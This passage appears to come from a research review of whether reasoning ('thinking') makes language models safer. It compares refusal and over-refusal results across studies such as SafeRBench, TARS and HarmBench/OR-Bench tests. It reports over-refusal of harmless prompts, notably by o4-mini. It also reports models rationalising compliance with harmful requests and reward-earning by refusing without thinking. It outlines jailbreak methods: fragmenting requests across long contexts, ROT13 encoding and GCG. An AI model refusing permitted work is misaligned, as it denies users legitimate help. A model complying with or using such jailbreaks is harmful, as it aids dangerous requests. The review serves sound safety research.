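Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, got a different result for the middle sizes. They gave Qwen3 models 1,128 harmful requests of low, medium and high severity, with thinking on and off, and graded how dangerous and how usable each answer was. Thinking made the 0.6B model riskier, as in the table. It made the mid-sized models safer, as they refused more often and their answers were less usable, but it made the largest model (235B) riskier. Gao and colleagues attribute the last result to a strong tendency to help, which leads the model to reinterpret a harmful goal as a legitimate one. Their test contains no harmless requests, so the mid-sized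 models may have refused more requests of every kind. Their grades also measure the severity of an answer, which can fall even while the number of unsafe answers rises.

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) compares reasoning models with chat models from the same family. The researchers tested 18 models on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench, and repeated the test three times with new samples. They scored each model by its refusal gap, as in the earlier table, but on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows the five matched pairs, with differences computed before rounding.

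| Reasoning model | Score | Chat model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.72 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.43 | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| o4-mini | 0.47 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.83 | −0.36 |

With this number of prompts, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 or more, so the QwQ and Gemini pairs are best read as ties. DeepSeek-R1 is the only reasoning model with a clear lead. The result for o4-mini depends entirely on counting over-refusal. It refused 96 per cent of the harmful prompts, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, but it also refused 49 per cent of the harmless ones.

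Most of these pairs differ in much more than thinking, including size, training data and release date. The Qwen3-235B pair is the closest to a controlled comparison because both versions share a base model. The thinking version did 6.7 points worse on harmful prompts and 15.3 points worse on harmless prompts, which is consistent with the SafeRBench result for a model of the same size.

The researchers also instructed seven reasoning models to answer directly, to keep them from thinking. Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped thinking. Gemini's score barely changed, while o4-mini's fell from 0.45 to 0.22, which the researchers take as evidence that o4-mini's safety depends on its thinking. However, the scores of four of the five models that kept thinking also fell by 0.17 to 0.31. The instruction itself seems to lower scores, so o4-mini's drop is weak evidence that its safety depends on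 thinking.

### Thinking that adapts to the prompt

Matching the average number of thinking tokens to equalise test-time thinking can mislead when a model decides how long to think about each prompt. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with a method called TARS.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and lightly fine-tuned it on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 1,000 harmful prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, rewarding safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts were ambiguous, meaning that they sounded dangerous. The mixture was necessary because, when the researchers trained on harmful prompts alone, the model learned to earn the reward by refusing without thinking, and its responses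 became very short.

The researchers then measured the trained model's responses to four kinds of request in SORRY-Bench.

| Kind of request | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 |
| Help with crimes | 306 | 249 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 |

TARS averages 356 thinking tokens over the four kinds of prompt. If a researcher matches this by giving a refusal-trained model exactly 356 tokens on every prompt, the control model gets 66 more tokens than TARS averages on hate speech, where the decision is easy, and 101 fewer on advice, where it is hard. If the researcher instead caps TARS at 356 tokens, its typical reasoning about advice stops more than a fifth short of its end. Either comparison could show a gap between the models that depends on how the tokens were distributed across the kinds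 of prompt, even though both models used the same total.

Matching the length prompt by prompt would remove this difference, but it would also remove part of what the training taught, since Kim and colleagues' model learned how long to think as well as what to think. That skill could be defined as an effect of training or of test-time compute, and a study should state which definition it uses.

The length of the thinking is also a poor guide to its content. In the table, reasoning and answers grow together, so part of the extra reasoning may be planning for a longer answer. *RAPO* separates safety reasoning from the rest by labelling each sentence of the thinking as related to safety or not. Safety took up a larger share of the thinking before refusals than before successful jailbreaks, and that share shrank as the attacks became more complex. But the comparison is biased, because a model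 that decides to comply then plans its answer, which lowers the share of safety reasoning whether or not that reasoning affected the decision.

The 18-model study has a clearer example of longer thinking that was less effective. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, wrote an average of 4,729 characters of reasoning, compared with R1's 3,533. The smaller model refused 65 per cent of the harmful prompts and R1 refused 85 per cent, while both refused 8 per cent of the harmless ones. The researchers attribute R1's better result to its reinforcement learning, though R1 is also about twenty times larger.

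TARS offers a better-matched test of training with and without reasoning, because its baselines used the same prompts and matched compute. One baseline learned to copy eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt, including their reasoning. Another went through the same reinforcement learning as TARS but without reasoning. TARS had the best balance of safety and over-refusal, averaged over four kinds of attack. The reinforcement learning baseline did better than the one that copied reasoning, so in this comparison a good training signal helped more than a teacher's rationales. The order of these two baselines reversed under GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights to optimise a string of text. The researchers aimed GCG at the start of the thinking section, which left a reasoning model the chance to write a safe answer afterwards.

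Part of the advantage of TARS was present before any thinking began. Kim and colleagues compared the trained models' internal states at the end of the prompt and found that TARS separated attacks from harmless prompts more widely than the version without reasoning did. They measured this on a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances. If the finding holds, training a model to reason improves the early judgement that the Princeton probe detects, and a rationale-trained model could be safer than a refusal-trained one even with its thinking switched off.

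### Why the studies disagree

The kind of attack explains much of the disagreement. Thinking helps most when the model must do some work before the harm or the rule is apparent. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through documents and asked a neutral question about the whole. Fifteen models responded safely to every request when it appeared in one piece without surrounding text. When they had to assemble the request, the average rate of safe responses fell to between 52 and 60 per cent, and with 64,000 tokens of surrounding text it fell to between 40 and 45 per cent. The models could reconstruct harmless objectives split in the same way, so the drop was mostly not due to a failure to understand. Higher reasoning effort made them refuse more often but did not eliminate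 the drop. The ROT13 request in OpenAI's account of deliberative alignment is similar, because the model has to decode the text before it can recognise the harm.

However, thinking doesn't always help models recognize harm in disguised prompts. WildJailbreak's prompts are also disguised, and thinking made the Qwen3 models more likely to answer them. Extra thinking time helps only if the model uses it to check for harm. Yong and Bach's models, for example, used it to find reasons to comply.

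Of the four models the Princeton researchers tested, thinking reduced harmful answers only in GPT-OSS-20B, which, like the o1 models, comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's safety training may teach its models to use thinking time to look for policy violations. If so, thinking might also have increased over-refusal in o1-preview and o1-mini, as it did in GPT-OSS-20B, but the study did not measure this on the same scale.

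Zaremba and colleagues also compared less thinking with more, never switching it off, whereas studies of Qwen3 compared no thinking with some. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B was equally safe with 100 thinking tokens and with 16,000, but in other studies it became somewhat less safe when thinking was turned on. Qwen3's developers trained the two modes differently, so the change may come from the mode and not from the number of tokens. If so, an on-off comparison would be a poor substitute for a test of length.

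The choice of judge can affect the measured result more than thinking does. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 41 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts according to Llama-Guard-3, and complied with 86 per cent according to the Princeton team's four classifiers. The two measures count different things, because an answer can go along with a jailbreak's story without containing anything dangerous. They differ by about 44 points, while the effect of thinking on the same model was 6 points.

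Some tests leave little room for improvement. GPT-OSS-20B answered 4 per cent of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 10 per cent of those in StrongREJECT, compared with 23 per cent in WildJailbreak and 45 per cent in FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about national security risks. On AdvBench, thinking time could therefore lower the model's rate by at most 4 points, or two answers in a 50-question test.
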